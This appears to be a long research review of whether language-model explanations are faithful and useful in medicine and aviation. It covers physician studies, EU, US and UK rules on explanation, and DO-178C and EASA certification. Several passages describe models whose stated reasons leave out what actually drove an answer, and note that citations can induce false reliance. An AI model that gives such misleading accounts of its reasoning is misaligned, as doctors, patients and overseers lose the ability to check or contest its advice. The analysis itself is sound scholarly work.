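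Many medical products now show sources with their answers, so that a doctor can check the evidence rather than the model's reasoning. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from a system called CORA and passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

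Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The next table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was initially right, but not both.

| | Physician saw a supporting passage | Physician saw no supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
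| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were usually right to follow CORA when they thought a passage supported its answer. They saw such support in 144 decisions, and CORA was right in 121 of them. The physicians' final answers were right in 101, so they would have done better by always accepting CORA's answer in those cases. But when CORA was wrong, a supporting passage gave almost no protection, and physicians who thought it supported the wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one.

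Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that only 48 decisions tested resistance to wrong advice, and that no group saw CORA's answers without passages. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing the answer, so some may have called a passage supportive because they were already inclined to agree, in which case the passage did not cause the switch. Another experiment they cite suggests that the mere presence of citations can persuade people, who trusted a language model's answers more when the answers had citations, even randomly selected ones.

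### When an explanation helps

Explanations mostly helped people accept right advice, and they protected against wrong advice mainly when readers could see that something did not fit. This difference explains some of the apparent contradiction between these results. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but sources and inconsistencies within the explanation reduced reliance on wrong ones.

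Their own participants showed a similar pattern. Those who found a chain of thought helpful accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% for those who found it unhelpful. A confused or clumsy chain was thus a useful warning, which developers might remove if they polished the chain to raise users' ratings. Such flaws may also become rarer as models write more fluently, even when the answers are wrong.

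The other condition is that the reader can check the reason quickly. In the pneumonia case, a link to the allergy entry lets the doctor confirm in seconds that the record lists a severe reaction to penicillin. A guideline passage about doxycycline takes longer to read and contains nothing about this patient's allergy. Chanda and colleagues likewise distinguish a source that establishes the answer from one that only covers the topic. The screenshots in Banstola and colleagues' security reports also let readers check the reasons quickly.

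People who can check the answer directly may not need an explanation. In the exam experiment, participants who said they already knew the solution were most accurate when shown the answer alone, judging 80% correctly. Among those who thought they could solve the problem given time, arguments for and against raised accuracy from 47% to 64%. These subgroups were small, but the pattern suggests that explanations most help people who know enough to test a reason but not enough to judge the answer at once.

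Even a simple check takes time. Spitzer's radiologists had no upper time limit, whereas a pilot may have seconds and a security analyst may have thousands of alerts waiting. Evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. Such cases were few, so the experiment could have missed an effect on frequency. The experiments with language-model explanations described here involved doctors and members of the public, so their results may not apply in a cockpit or a control room.

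### Researchers rely on these texts too

Even specialists who build AI systems sometimes treat a model's chain of thought as a true account of its computation. Barez and colleagues surveyed 1,000 papers from between April 30, 2024 and June 5, 2025 whose abstracts mentioned chain-of-thought methods, and found that 21.7% relied on the chain in this way. GPT-4o read excerpts from each paper and assigned it to one of five levels, from no claim about interpretability to a safety argument that depends on the visible reasoning. The 21.7% combines the top two levels, with 18.6% of papers using the chain as evidence within a method, for example to diagnose a model's errors, and 3.1% relying on it for safety or deployment.

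The overall figure is probably too high. When the researchers classified 100 of the papers by hand, they rejected 10 that GPT-4o had placed in the top two levels. A typical sample of that size would contain only about 22 such papers, so GPT-4o may have been wrong about nearly half of them. The true share could be closer to 12%, plus any papers that GPT-4o missed. Most of the disputed papers used chains of thought in their methods without explicitly claiming that the chains explained the model.

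Barez and colleagues also checked papers in high-stakes fields and found higher shares, 14 of 35 (40%) in medicine and 14 of 37 on autonomous robots. With so few papers, the true share in medicine could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 56%. The survey also ended before many of the 2026 experiments on faithfulness appeared, so practice may have changed since.

An engineer who relies on an unfaithful chain of thought may repair the wrong part of a system. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a road sign. Engineers who read in the chain of thought that there are no obstacles ahead may look for the fault in object detection rather than in classification.

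### Judging reasons by the actions they support

Because faithfulness is hard to measure, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers also judge self-explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make and act on informed decisions. In medicine, a model could present the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Researchers would then compare the doctor's accuracy, confidence, workload and speed with and without the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues do not run such a test, but the experiments with radiologists and exam problems are close to it.

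The proposal is practical because observing what doctors do doesn't require access to the model's internals. It also allows for the possibility that an unfaithful reason can be useful. Barez and colleagues describe a model that copies a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data, then justifies it with textbook knowledge. A doctor can check the textbook argument against the patient and may correctly accept the diagnosis.

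If doctors act on reasons that are persuasive but wrong, and the model is usually right, average results can improve even though they catch fewer of its errors, as in the example of 100 recommendations. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary tool, which highlights random words but still improves decisions, would also score well. A test of actionability therefore has to report results separately for right and wrong advice and give more weight to the errors that cause the most harm.

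Herrewijnen and colleagues say that actionability complements faithfulness but does not replace it, and that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Yet they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments to evaluate rather than as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. These positions are consistent only if the person can check the argument independently. A person who cannot check it is relying on the model and needs to know what its answer depends on.

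Suppose a model's explanations have helped doctors prescribe correctly for 200 patients. For the next patient, the model relies on a colleague's mistaken note, and its explanation describes a penicillin allergy as a harmless childhood rash. A doctor who trusts the explanation because the previous 200 were useful may prescribe amoxicillin without opening the allergy entry, which shows that the reaction was severe.

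## What do the law and medical regulators require to be explained?

A doctor who cannot check a model's argument needs to know what its answer depends on, and so does a patient who wants to contest the decision. Whether they can demand this information depends on the country, the kind of software and how much a human was involved in the decision. The rules oblige different organisations to provide different things, although people often speak of a single "right to explanation". A patient may have a right to learn the logic behind an automated decision, or the main elements of a decision in which AI played a part. A hospital may get only instructions for using the software.

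### The logic of an automated decision

In the European Union, the strongest right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

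Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. But the score that Dun & Bradstreet then sent her showed very good credit standing. The company also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this account did not match the assessment that had led to the refusal.

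The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must therefore be faithful, so a plausible account of some other procedure would not be enough. A company cannot meet the requirement by sending a complex formula or describing every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also cannot refuse on the ground that the calculation is too complicated to explain. For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

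That suggestion describes a counterfactual, which a hospital can produce for a language model. The hospital can change an entry in the record, run the model several times and report whether the recommendation changes, even though it cannot say how billions of weights led to that recommendation. The report would be accurate but might be incomplete, because changing one entry at a time could miss facts that each lead to the same answer on their own, such as the allergy entry and the colleague's note.

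The ruling does less to help people check whether an explanation is true. An Austrian court-appointed expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation. The CJEU did not require this list. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets normally override the right of access.

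An authority that receives a credit formula can recalculate the score, but if it receives a language model's weights, it will have the same difficulty interpreting them as the researchers who study them. A hospital may also be unable to provide the weights because it rents the model from a company that keeps them secret. The hospital would normally still have the duty to explain, because that duty falls on the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data.

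### When a doctor signs the decision

An earlier CJEU ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), weakens any argument by a hospital that Article 22 does not apply because its doctors make the decisions. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU held that an automated credit score is itself a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

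On a broad reading of *SCHUFA*, a model's recommendation would also count as an automated decision if doctors almost always followed it. On a narrow reading, the case concerns a probability that one company calculates and another uses to decide on contracts. A doctor who examines the patient and can reject the advice has not handed over the decision in that way. The narrow reading is reasonable if the doctor forms an independent view. But many of the physicians who used CORA gave up a correct answer when a passage seemed to support CORA's wrong one, so a doctor's signature is weak evidence of an independent view. A hospital would have a better case if it could show how often its doctors reject the model's advice, particularly when the advice is wrong.

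A fully automatic refusal of care could be unlawful even if it were explained. Article 22 forbids solely automated decisions based on health data unless the patient has explicitly consented or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions require suitable safeguards.

### Instructions for the hospital

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a law firm's summary, explains that most medical AI falls into this class. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if the device rules require an outside body to assess the product. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may fall outside the class.

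Article 13 governs what the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must give the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, tested accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight.

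The two items on the list that come closest to an explanation are the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and information that helps the deployer interpret that output. Both are required only "where applicable". A provider could argue that the first does not apply to a model that cannot reliably explain its answers, but the general duty to make the output interpretable would remain. An honest provider might warn doctors in the instructions that a language model's stated reasons often omit what determined its answer. Article 13 does not entitle the patient to any information.

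Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a design that lets people oversee the system. This includes being able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. The article does not require a faithful explanation, though one could help. An explanation that is only persuasive might not, just as GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did not help radiologists reject its wrong diagnoses.

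### Who can use Article 86?

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can cover a decision by a doctor who relied partly on a model.

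But the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. Medical devices instead count as high-risk through the product laws in Section A of Annex I. A model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device therefore falls outside Article 86.

Annex III also lists some medical uses. Its entry on essential services includes emergency patient triage (sorting patients by urgency) and systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare. It is less clear whether advice on admission counts as triage, because staff may already have sorted the patient by urgency. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on classification on May 19, 2026. The final version may help with such cases.

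Article 86 does not cover cybersecurity tools either. Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as systems that manage electricity supply or important digital networks. A recital, which guides the interpretation of the Act, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Article 86 also exempts every system under point 2, so it would not apply even if a security tool fell under that point. An analyst or company harmed by a wrongly closed alert therefore has no right under the AI Act to learn why the model classified the alert as harmless.

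| System | Main route to high-risk status | Does Article 86 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device that advises a doctor on treatment | Annex I, Section A | No, unless Annex III also lists the use |
| Emergency patient triage | Annex III, essential services | Yes |
| AI in an aircraft | Annex I, Section B, which leaves the detailed requirements to aviation law | No |
| Tool used solely to detect cyberattacks | Usually none | No |
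| Software that monitors employees' behaviour, including for security | Annex III, employment | Yes, if it leads to a decision that significantly affects an employee |

The GDPR may fill part of the gap. If software automatically closes a customer's bank account because it suspects an intrusion, the customer may have a right to know the logic behind that decision. The analyst who has to judge the alert does not get this right, because the decision is not about the analyst.

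People disagree about how much Article 86 adds where it does apply. An opinion published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, stresses that the right is limited to the areas in Annex III and matters only when the GDPR does not already provide an explanation. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

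The difference would affect the letter a patient receives. A hospital that followed the wording closely could write that a model advised against admission, that the doctor agreed, and that the main grounds were normal oxygen and blood pressure. This letter would cover the model's role and the elements of the doctor's decision. But if the model's advice depended on something else, a patient who wasn't told might not be able to challenge the decision effectively. BEUC's reading is closer to the purpose of the right, but the text does not expressly require a hospital to explain how the model arrived at its output.

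### Rights with uncertain dates

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postpones the Act's rules on classification and its main requirements for high-risk systems. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the new start dates, which are December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I, including medical devices.

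The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Read literally, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since August 2, 2026, the date given in *Article 86* on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu. The opposing argument is that Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so the right exists but does not yet cover any system. The literal reading has the stronger basis in the text, because lawmakers could have named Article 86 in the postponement and did not. A patient who invokes the right now is still likely to face the opposing argument from the hospital.

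Medical devices may soon be exempt from most of the AI Act. During the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament proposed moving them to Section B of Annex I, where aviation already is. The campaign group Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that the devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful obligations. The final Omnibus left them in Section A, but the Commission's separate reform of the device laws, proposed in December 2025, would also move them to Section B. The AI Act would then apply to them only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Germany's TÜV association of testing bodies objected in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). The Parliament will vote on the reform this December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

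### The American test

The main American rule on explaining medical software determines which products the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but gives patients no right to an explanation. In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the resulting division between "device" software, which the FDA regulates, and "non-device" software, which it does not.

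Software must meet four criteria to escape regulation:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

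The FDA issued its current interpretation, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on January 29, 2026, replacing a January 6 version that differed only slightly. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency made the January 6 changes without asking for public comment, and that its commissioner presented them as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI. The guidance is not legally binding and mentions AI only in passing.

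The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the information the software uses and explaining in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and which data are missing. These recommendations apply however complex or secret the software is.

In one of its more lenient examples, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that suggests one specific antibiotic after considering a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. This applies only if just one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A language model that recommends doxycycline to the pneumonia patient's doctor is a similar product.

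A language model would still have trouble with the details of what the FDA asks for. The FDA expects recommendations to use information from well-understood and accepted sources, but a model that answers from its weights cannot reliably identify where its knowledge came from. A system that retrieves a current guideline and shows the passage comes closer to meeting this expectation. The FDA also wants doctors to know enough about the data behind the software to judge whether the data represent their own patients, but a company that builds a medical product on another company's model may be unable to describe the data used to train that model.

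Software meant for urgent decisions may not qualify for the exemption. The FDA considers that when a decision is critical and time-sensitive, a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and automation bias increases. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not defined when a decision is time-critical. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review think the term could cover many healthcare settings.

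### Would an unfaithful but checkable reason pass?

Suppose the model recommends doxycycline because of the colleague's note, but cites only the penicillin allergy. The doctor can open the allergy entry and a treatment guideline, and both support the choice. Whether the doctor has reviewed "the basis" for the recommendation depends on what "basis" means.

The law could be read as requiring an explanation of the medical grounds for a recommendation. It aims to keep doctors from relying primarily on software, and a doctor who checks the patient's allergies and the relevant guideline is using their own judgement, however the model reached its recommendation. On this reading, an explanation that misdescribes the model's reasoning can still meet the requirement if it is medically sound and the doctor has time to check it.

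The word could also mean whatever the software used to reach the recommendation. One of the FDA's examples supports this stricter reading. A program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion partly because the doctor cannot find out the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". If a colleague's note reversed the model's choice of drug, the note was a key variable, and an explanation that omits it would fail for the same reason.

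The examples of software that passes do not show which reading is correct. In one, a program compares a kidney patient's data with the criteria in a guideline and shows how they match. The reasons on the screen are the ones the program used, so both readings give the same result. The readings can give different results for a language model, because the reasons it displays may not be the ones it used.

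The stricter reading fits the mammogram example better, but an unfaithful explanation might still pass in practice because the FDA does not ask developers to test whether the stated reasons influenced the model. It says some developers may need usability testing, but this can only show whether doctors understand the reasons. A developer would have a much weaker claim to the exemption if its own tests had shown that notes often change the recommendation without appearing in the explanation.

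Software that fails the test is classed as a device rather than banned, and the FDA can then require evidence of safety and effectiveness that does not depend on the model's explanations.

### Recommendations in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom is still deciding how to regulate medical AI. On September 10, 2026, its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), with recommendations for a future framework. The recommendations cover regulation throughout a product's life, responsibility across the health system, and "trust, transparency and predictability", but do not themselves give patients any new right.

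The commission's chairs, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, write that the worth of AI has to be shown through evidence of its benefits, safety and wider consequences. They also report that the public wants human oversight and clear accountability. A regulator could meet these demands without requiring an explanation of how the model computes its answers. Transparency might mean telling patients that a hospital used AI, publishing test results or giving reasons for one decision. Only the last raises the problem of faithfulness.

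For now, patients who want an explanation must rely mainly on data-protection law. As amended in 2025, the law provides for people to receive information about significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and to contest them. British courts may consider the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling but do not have to follow it.

### One recommendation under three regimes

In a hypothetical case, a patient arrives at an emergency department with a chest infection. A language model built into the hospital's software reads her record and recommends sending her home. It correctly cites her normal oxygen level and blood pressure as reasons. But the recommendation depends on a sentence in a letter from her family doctor, who wrote without giving reasons that she can manage at home. Without that sentence, the model recommends admission. The emergency doctor reads the explanation and sends her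 home, and she returns two days later seriously ill.

In the EU, she can ask the hospital for the personal data it holds about her. The CJEU held that CK could use her right of access to obtain the credit profile the phone company had relied on, so the patient could probably obtain the model's recommendation too. She has a clear right to the logic behind it only if the recommendation counts as an automated decision, which depends on how strongly the doctor drew on it. If she has that right, the hospital must mention the letter, because it was part of what the model actually applied. Under Article 86, she would first have to show that the system performs emergency triage, and the hospital might reply that the article does not yet cover any system.

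In the United States, the software would probably be a device because the decision is urgent. The FDA classes software as a device if it predicts hospitalisation for heart failure or indicates whether a stroke patient should go to a specialist centre. If the model instead advised on a planned admission next month, its developer could try to meet the four criteria for software that is not a device. In either case, this rule would give the patient no right to an explanation.

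In the United Kingdom, the patient's rights would depend on whether the emergency doctor was meaningfully involved in the decision. If the doctor examined her and weighed the advice, the rules on automated decisions would not apply. She would have a stronger claim under those rules if the doctor only clicked "accept".

| Rule | What the patient can demand | What the doctor or hospital receives | Must the explanation mention the letter? |
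|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The procedure and principles actually applied, if the decision counts as automated | Nothing | Yes, if the right applies |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Nothing | Instructions and means of oversight, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No express duty |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the decision's main elements, if this is triage | Nothing | Disputed |
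| FDA exemption | Nothing | The basis for the recommendation, if the developer seeks the exemption | Only on the stricter reading |
| UK data-protection law | Information about the decision, if no human was meaningfully involved | Nothing | Unsettled |

### What no current method can show

The duty to explain the procedure "actually applied" requires more than anyone can now demonstrate for a large language model. A hospital can test whether the family doctor's letter changed the recommendation, but only if someone suspects that it did. The hospital cannot show that it has found every important influence in a record of several thousand words. An attribution graph would not solve this problem, because it requires access to the model's internals and often gives little insight even for short prompts.

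A court might accept tests showing how changes to a patient's data would have changed the model's decision, as the CJEU suggested for credit profiles. This would be a sensible compromise if the hospital repeated the tests, varied several facts together and disclosed what it had not tested. If a court required a fuller explanation, the model's complexity would not excuse the hospital from giving one. The hospital would have to avoid using the model for solely automated decisions, or use a simpler system whose rules it could state.

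For most medical uses, however, the law requires much less than the phrase "right to explanation" suggests. If a doctor makes a genuine decision with a model's help, the GDPR right to information about the model's logic may not apply. The AI Act does not prohibit systems that nobody can fully explain, and none of these rules expressly requires a hospital to disclose a model's chain of thought or test whether it is faithful. The FDA's fourth criterion requires the basis for a recommendation to be reviewable, but a developer can avoid this requirement by accepting regulation of the software as a device.

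## What does aviation certification ask for, and could a language model meet it?

If a program's failure could contribute to a crash, the aircraft manufacturer must satisfy a regulator before the program enters service. Some American developers of medical software can avoid regulation by showing that a person could check the software's reasons, but aircraft manufacturers have no such exemption. The EU's AI Act leaves the detailed requirements to aviation law, so aviation authorities decide how much evidence is enough.

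### A requirement, a line of code and a test

Developers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that the American organisation RTCA published in 2011. They must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They must also be able to start from any piece of code and find the requirement it serves. Suppose a requirement states that the crew must hear a warning whenever the aircraft is below 1,000 feet with its landing gear up. A programmer could implement it like this:

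```c
if (height_ft < 1000 && !gear_down) {
    sound_warning();
}
```

Three tests check the code against the requirement.

| Height | Landing gear | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 900 feet | Up | Warning |
| 1,100 feet | Up | Silence |
| 900 feet | Down | Silence |

For the most critical software, DO-178C requires tests showing that every condition in the code can change the outcome on its own. The first two tests differ only in height and give different results, so the height condition matters. The first and third differ only in the landing gear and also give different results, so the landing gear condition matters too.

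Tracing code back to requirements catches code that no requirement calls for. If a programmer had left in a third condition that sounds the warning in a maintenance mode, these tests would never trigger it. A report on which code the tests had exercised would show that the condition was untested, and the team would have to find a requirement for it or delete the condition.

A neural network can pass such checks even though they reveal nothing about its behaviour. Its code consists mostly of loops that multiply numbers by weights and add up the results, so processing one image can run nearly every line. Those lines can be traced to a requirement to do the arithmetic. But the behaviour comes from the weights, and no engineer can identify the ones that implement a requirement such as "ignore the taxiway beside the runway". A model's explanation of its own output doesn't supply the missing trace,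 because it covers only that output, and a trace must cover every input.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers therefore often resort to testing the network with examples kept out of its training. But DO-178C states that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors.

### Three billion hours without a failure

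The reliability target shows why testing is not enough. For large airliners, the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) want a catastrophic failure to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or $10^{-9}$ per hour. If failures occur at random at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. For 95% confidence that the rate is below the target, $n$ must be so large that a system failing at exactly the target rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through:

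$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{10^{-9}} = 3 \times 10^{9} \text{ hours}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of failure-free hours required is about three divided by the target failure rate per hour. One aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 340,000 years to reach that number. Valentin and colleagues estimate that there are about 40 million commercial flights a year worldwide. If flights last two hours on average, all of them together would take about 37 years to reach it. A single failure would raise the required total to 4.7 billion hours, and retraining the network would restart the count.

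Less serious failures have easier targets, and DO-178C demands less of the software that could cause them.

| Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Software level | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | A | Every condition, shown to matter on its own |
| Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | B | Every decision, with each outcome |
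| Major | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | C | Every statement |

Levels D and E cover software whose failure would have a minor effect or none. Developers cannot fly enough test hours to show that ordinary software meets $10^{-9}$ either, so a software level sets how much evidence about design, tracing and review they must produce instead, not a failure rate. The same limit on testing applies to a trained network, but its developer also cannot produce the full trace.

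The loss matters less at the lower levels. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that researchers have fitted some machine-learning systems, including one that classifies runway signs, into existing development processes up to level C. Christensen and colleagues say developers need methods made for AI above that level.

### EASA's substitute for the trace

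EASA has published such methods in a series of concept papers. Issue 02 (March 2024) covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives and not yet definitive guidance, but manufacturers can use it to prepare an application.

In a summary for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how much they leave to people. These levels are separate from the software levels A to E. The invented examples below concern a system that helps a crew choose another airport in bad weather.

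| EASA level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Collects weather reports in the background |
| 1 | Assists a person, who decides | Recommends an airport |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | Enters the new route, which the crew can cancel |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention | Diverts the aircraft by itself |

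EASA's main substitute for tracing is learning assurance, which is evidence about the data, the training process and the finished model. In objective LM-04, EASA asks for numerical limits on how much worse the model might do on new inputs than on those used in development. It also asks the applicant to verify the trained model against its requirements (LM-10), and then to do the same for the version that will run on the aircraft (IMP-11).

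All of this evidence applies only within an operational design domain (ODD), a precise description of the conditions the AI has to work in. For a landing camera, it might specify ranges of visibility, sun angle and runway width. In DM-08, one of its suggested ways to comply, EASA asks for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set". The manufacturer can then say that an output arose in conditions the tests covered, even though it cannot say which rule produced the output.

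EASA does not say how to demonstrate this coverage. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose dividing each condition into ranges, or bins, and requiring at least one test for every relevant combination:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{relevant combinations with a test}}{\text{all relevant combinations}} = 1$$

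Their example is a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It depends on only five quantities: the difference in height, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until they are closest and the previous instruction. At the resolution the researchers chose, these give about 55 million combinations, or bins. The researchers remove those that cannot matter, since two aircraft 1,000 feet apart in height, for instance, will not collide one second from now. Their method cut the space they had to check by about 60%. They acknowledge that a test in every bin is only a precondition for safety, because the system could still fail at another point in the same bin.

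### One explanation for the crew, another for the investigator

EASA's guidance separates operational explainability, for people using the system, from development and post-operational explainability, for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the agency's newest draft, describes operational explainability as giving users the right information, in the right detail, at the right moment.

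Suppose the diversion aid recommends airport B and cites fog at airport A, but a dispatcher's remark that "B is easier for us" determined its answer. The crew can check the fog, the fuel and the runway length, and may reasonably accept the advice. An accident investigator needs to find the remark, but a stored self-explanation would cite the fog. The investigator can identify the remark as the cause only if the airline has kept the exact prompt, the model version and the sampling settings, so that someone can remove the remark and run the model again.

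EASA counts some monitoring as explainability, even though it doesn't give reasons for a decision. Valentin and colleagues list three items labelled EXP, which concern monitoring the system's inputs and outputs in operation. A system could detect that a camera image is too dark and warn the crew without explaining how it finds a runway.

### Rules still in draft

EASA is now turning this guidance into regulation. On November 10, 2025, it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the public comment period closed in March and that the agency had not responded to the comments by September. A second proposal, also unpublished by then, will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation.

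Issue 02 mentions language models as a form of hybrid AI but leaves them to later issues. Yet EASA's plan for the regulation, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, takes Issue 02 as its basis, so the first binding rules may rest on guidance that was not written for language models.

Proposed Issue 03, which EASA released on June 3, 2026, extends the guidance to level 3 systems. EASA's announcement (2026) also lists reinforcement learning and symbolic AI as additions, but doesn't mention language models. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft does cover language models and would allow ready-made models, subject to strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance.

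Those limits follow from the rest of EASA's approach. A manufacturer that buys a commercial language model usually cannot document its training data. Much of the learning assurance is therefore missing, and the manufacturer has to rely more on performance tests. If the model answers 30,000 independent and representative questions without a mistake, the rule of three supports an error rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. That might be enough for a search tool in a maintenance office, but it is far from $10^{-9}$ per flight hour.

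The blog post also describes a proposal to let applicants meet the requirements for one assurance level lower if their AI system demonstrably makes an operation safer overall. This would never apply to the most catastrophic failures.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles rather than a detailed list of objectives like EASA's. It favours starting with low-risk uses and distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A language model with fixed weights would count as "learned" AI, which is easier to certify, but fixed weights do not make its behaviour traceable.

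The United States and Europe may eventually rely on the same technical standard, AS6983. A joint group of the American engineering body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE is preparing it, and Christensen and colleagues still call it forthcoming. EASA says in Issue 02 that it expects to draw on the group's progress to complete its suggested ways of complying. For now, an applicant would have to agree much of the method with the regulator for each project.

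### A landing system that looks at the runway

Valentin and colleagues tried to show that a neural network for landing aircraft relies on the right parts of an image. The network locates the four corners of the runway, and other software can use them to calculate the aircraft's position. They broke the network's activations down into 512 features, using a method related to the sparse autoencoder, to try to separate "content", such as runway edges and markings, from "style", such as haze or the colours of a particular simulator.

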